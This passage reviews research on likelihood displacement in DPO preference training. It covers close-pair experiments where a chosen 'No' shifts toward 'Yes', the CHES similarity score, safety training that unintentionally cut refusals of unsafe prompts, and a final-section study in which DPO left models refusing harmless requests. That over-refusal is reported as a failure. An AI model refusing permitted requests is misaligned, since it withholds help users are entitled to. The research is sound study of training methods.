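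When Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy in a chat experiment, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with low-quality ones. On-policy data therefore seems to help most when the chosen responses are already good, although the TruthfulQA score dropped by about 2 points in the high-quality case.

### How "No" can turn into "Yes"

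The clearest case of harm comes from pairs whose two responses are too alike. In October 2024, Razin and colleagues reported an experiment in which the model said, in a single token, whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the tokens that became more likely.

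| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" after a space |

The size of a fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to the damage. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" to almost zero and raised that of "Yes". The steepest fall in the table came from training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", but it was harmless because the probability moved to other ways of writing "yes".

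This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector and a vector for the context. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which cancels whatever the two have in common. Suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is (0.2, −1). Moving the context vector that way changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" in proportion to 0.2, −0.2 and −1.24. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows because "Never" drops more, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the token vectors, which this example leaves out.

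For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's context vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The score has the same form as the earlier gradient condition for a fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but it takes much less compute because it requires no gradients.

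To test this, the researchers trained three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the chosen response's likelihood fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores it rose. A measure of how much wording the two responses shared did not predict the fall. The fall apparently depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the responses are, which a person reading them could easily misjudge. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a rejected response longer than the chosen one, so length can also contribute to the fall.

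### Training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and marked a refusal as better than an answer that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the better one. The models already refused fairly often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

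After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only aim of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The chosen likelihood also fell, and here the fall is nearly the same thing as the damage, because most chosen responses were refusals and the model stopped writing many of them. When both responses in a pair are refusals, training on that pair doesn't teach the model to refuse rather than comply. It only makes the rejected refusal less likely, and this also makes other refusals less likely because they are similar.

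Three changes prevented the drop: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and training on a separate set of responses with human labels. The filter raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did, and the chosen likelihood rose on the human-labelled set. The changes have different side effects, which strengthens the case that the drop itself does harm, but they may also have taught refusal more directly. The SFT term trains the model to imitate refusals, and the filter favours pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer.

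One of their checks complicates the explanation. When they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers, the chosen likelihood fell and refusals became rarer again. None of the chosen responses in these pairs were refusals, so a loss of chosen refusals can't explain the result. Lowering the probability of similar responses seems to have had effects beyond making the chosen one less likely.

These pairs were on-policy, like those that worked best in the Baichuan2 experiments. But Yan and colleagues paired the best and worst of eight solutions and dropped problems where all eight were good or all were bad, while Razin and colleagues took two responses and kept the near-ties. Clear differences within the pairs probably matter more than whether the model generated the responses.

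Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement may often be benign in that setting. They also leave open whether filtering by CHES score would improve ordinary chat models.

### Later tests of close pairs and safety training

Later experiments support the warning about close pairs, though less directly. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback's preference pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. The smaller the difference, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2. They suggest likelihood displacement as a reason. However, responses with similar ratings can differ in content, and a smaller difference in quality also gives the model less to learn.

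They then used DPO on most of the dataset and SFT on the chosen responses of the 7,387 closest pairs. The length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on the whole dataset, and SFT on those pairs worked better than leaving them out. So the chosen responses in close pairs can still be useful demonstrations. But the model did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 3.8% when SFT covered about half the dataset.

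Safety training can also produce the opposite of the refusal result. In *Suan* (September 2026), Cherednichenko and Klypa compared preference-training methods on eight families of open models. They used SFT to teach base models to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a public set of safety preferences. DPO made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests. The chosen likelihood fell markedly in Gemma-2, the only model for which they plot it.

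However, the DPO models also refused more harmless requests and wrote lower-quality responses. Cherednichenko and Klypa link these problems to the models' drift from the reference model. Their method, which penalises changes in the likelihood of both responses, avoided the steep fall and kept quality higher while remaining nearly as safe. It also changes how much weight each pair gets, so the improvement can't be attributed to the chosen likelihood alone. The study used different starting models and pairs from the refusal experiment, so it isn't a replication, but it shows that a large fall in chosen likelihood during safety training can leave a model refusing too much as well as too little.
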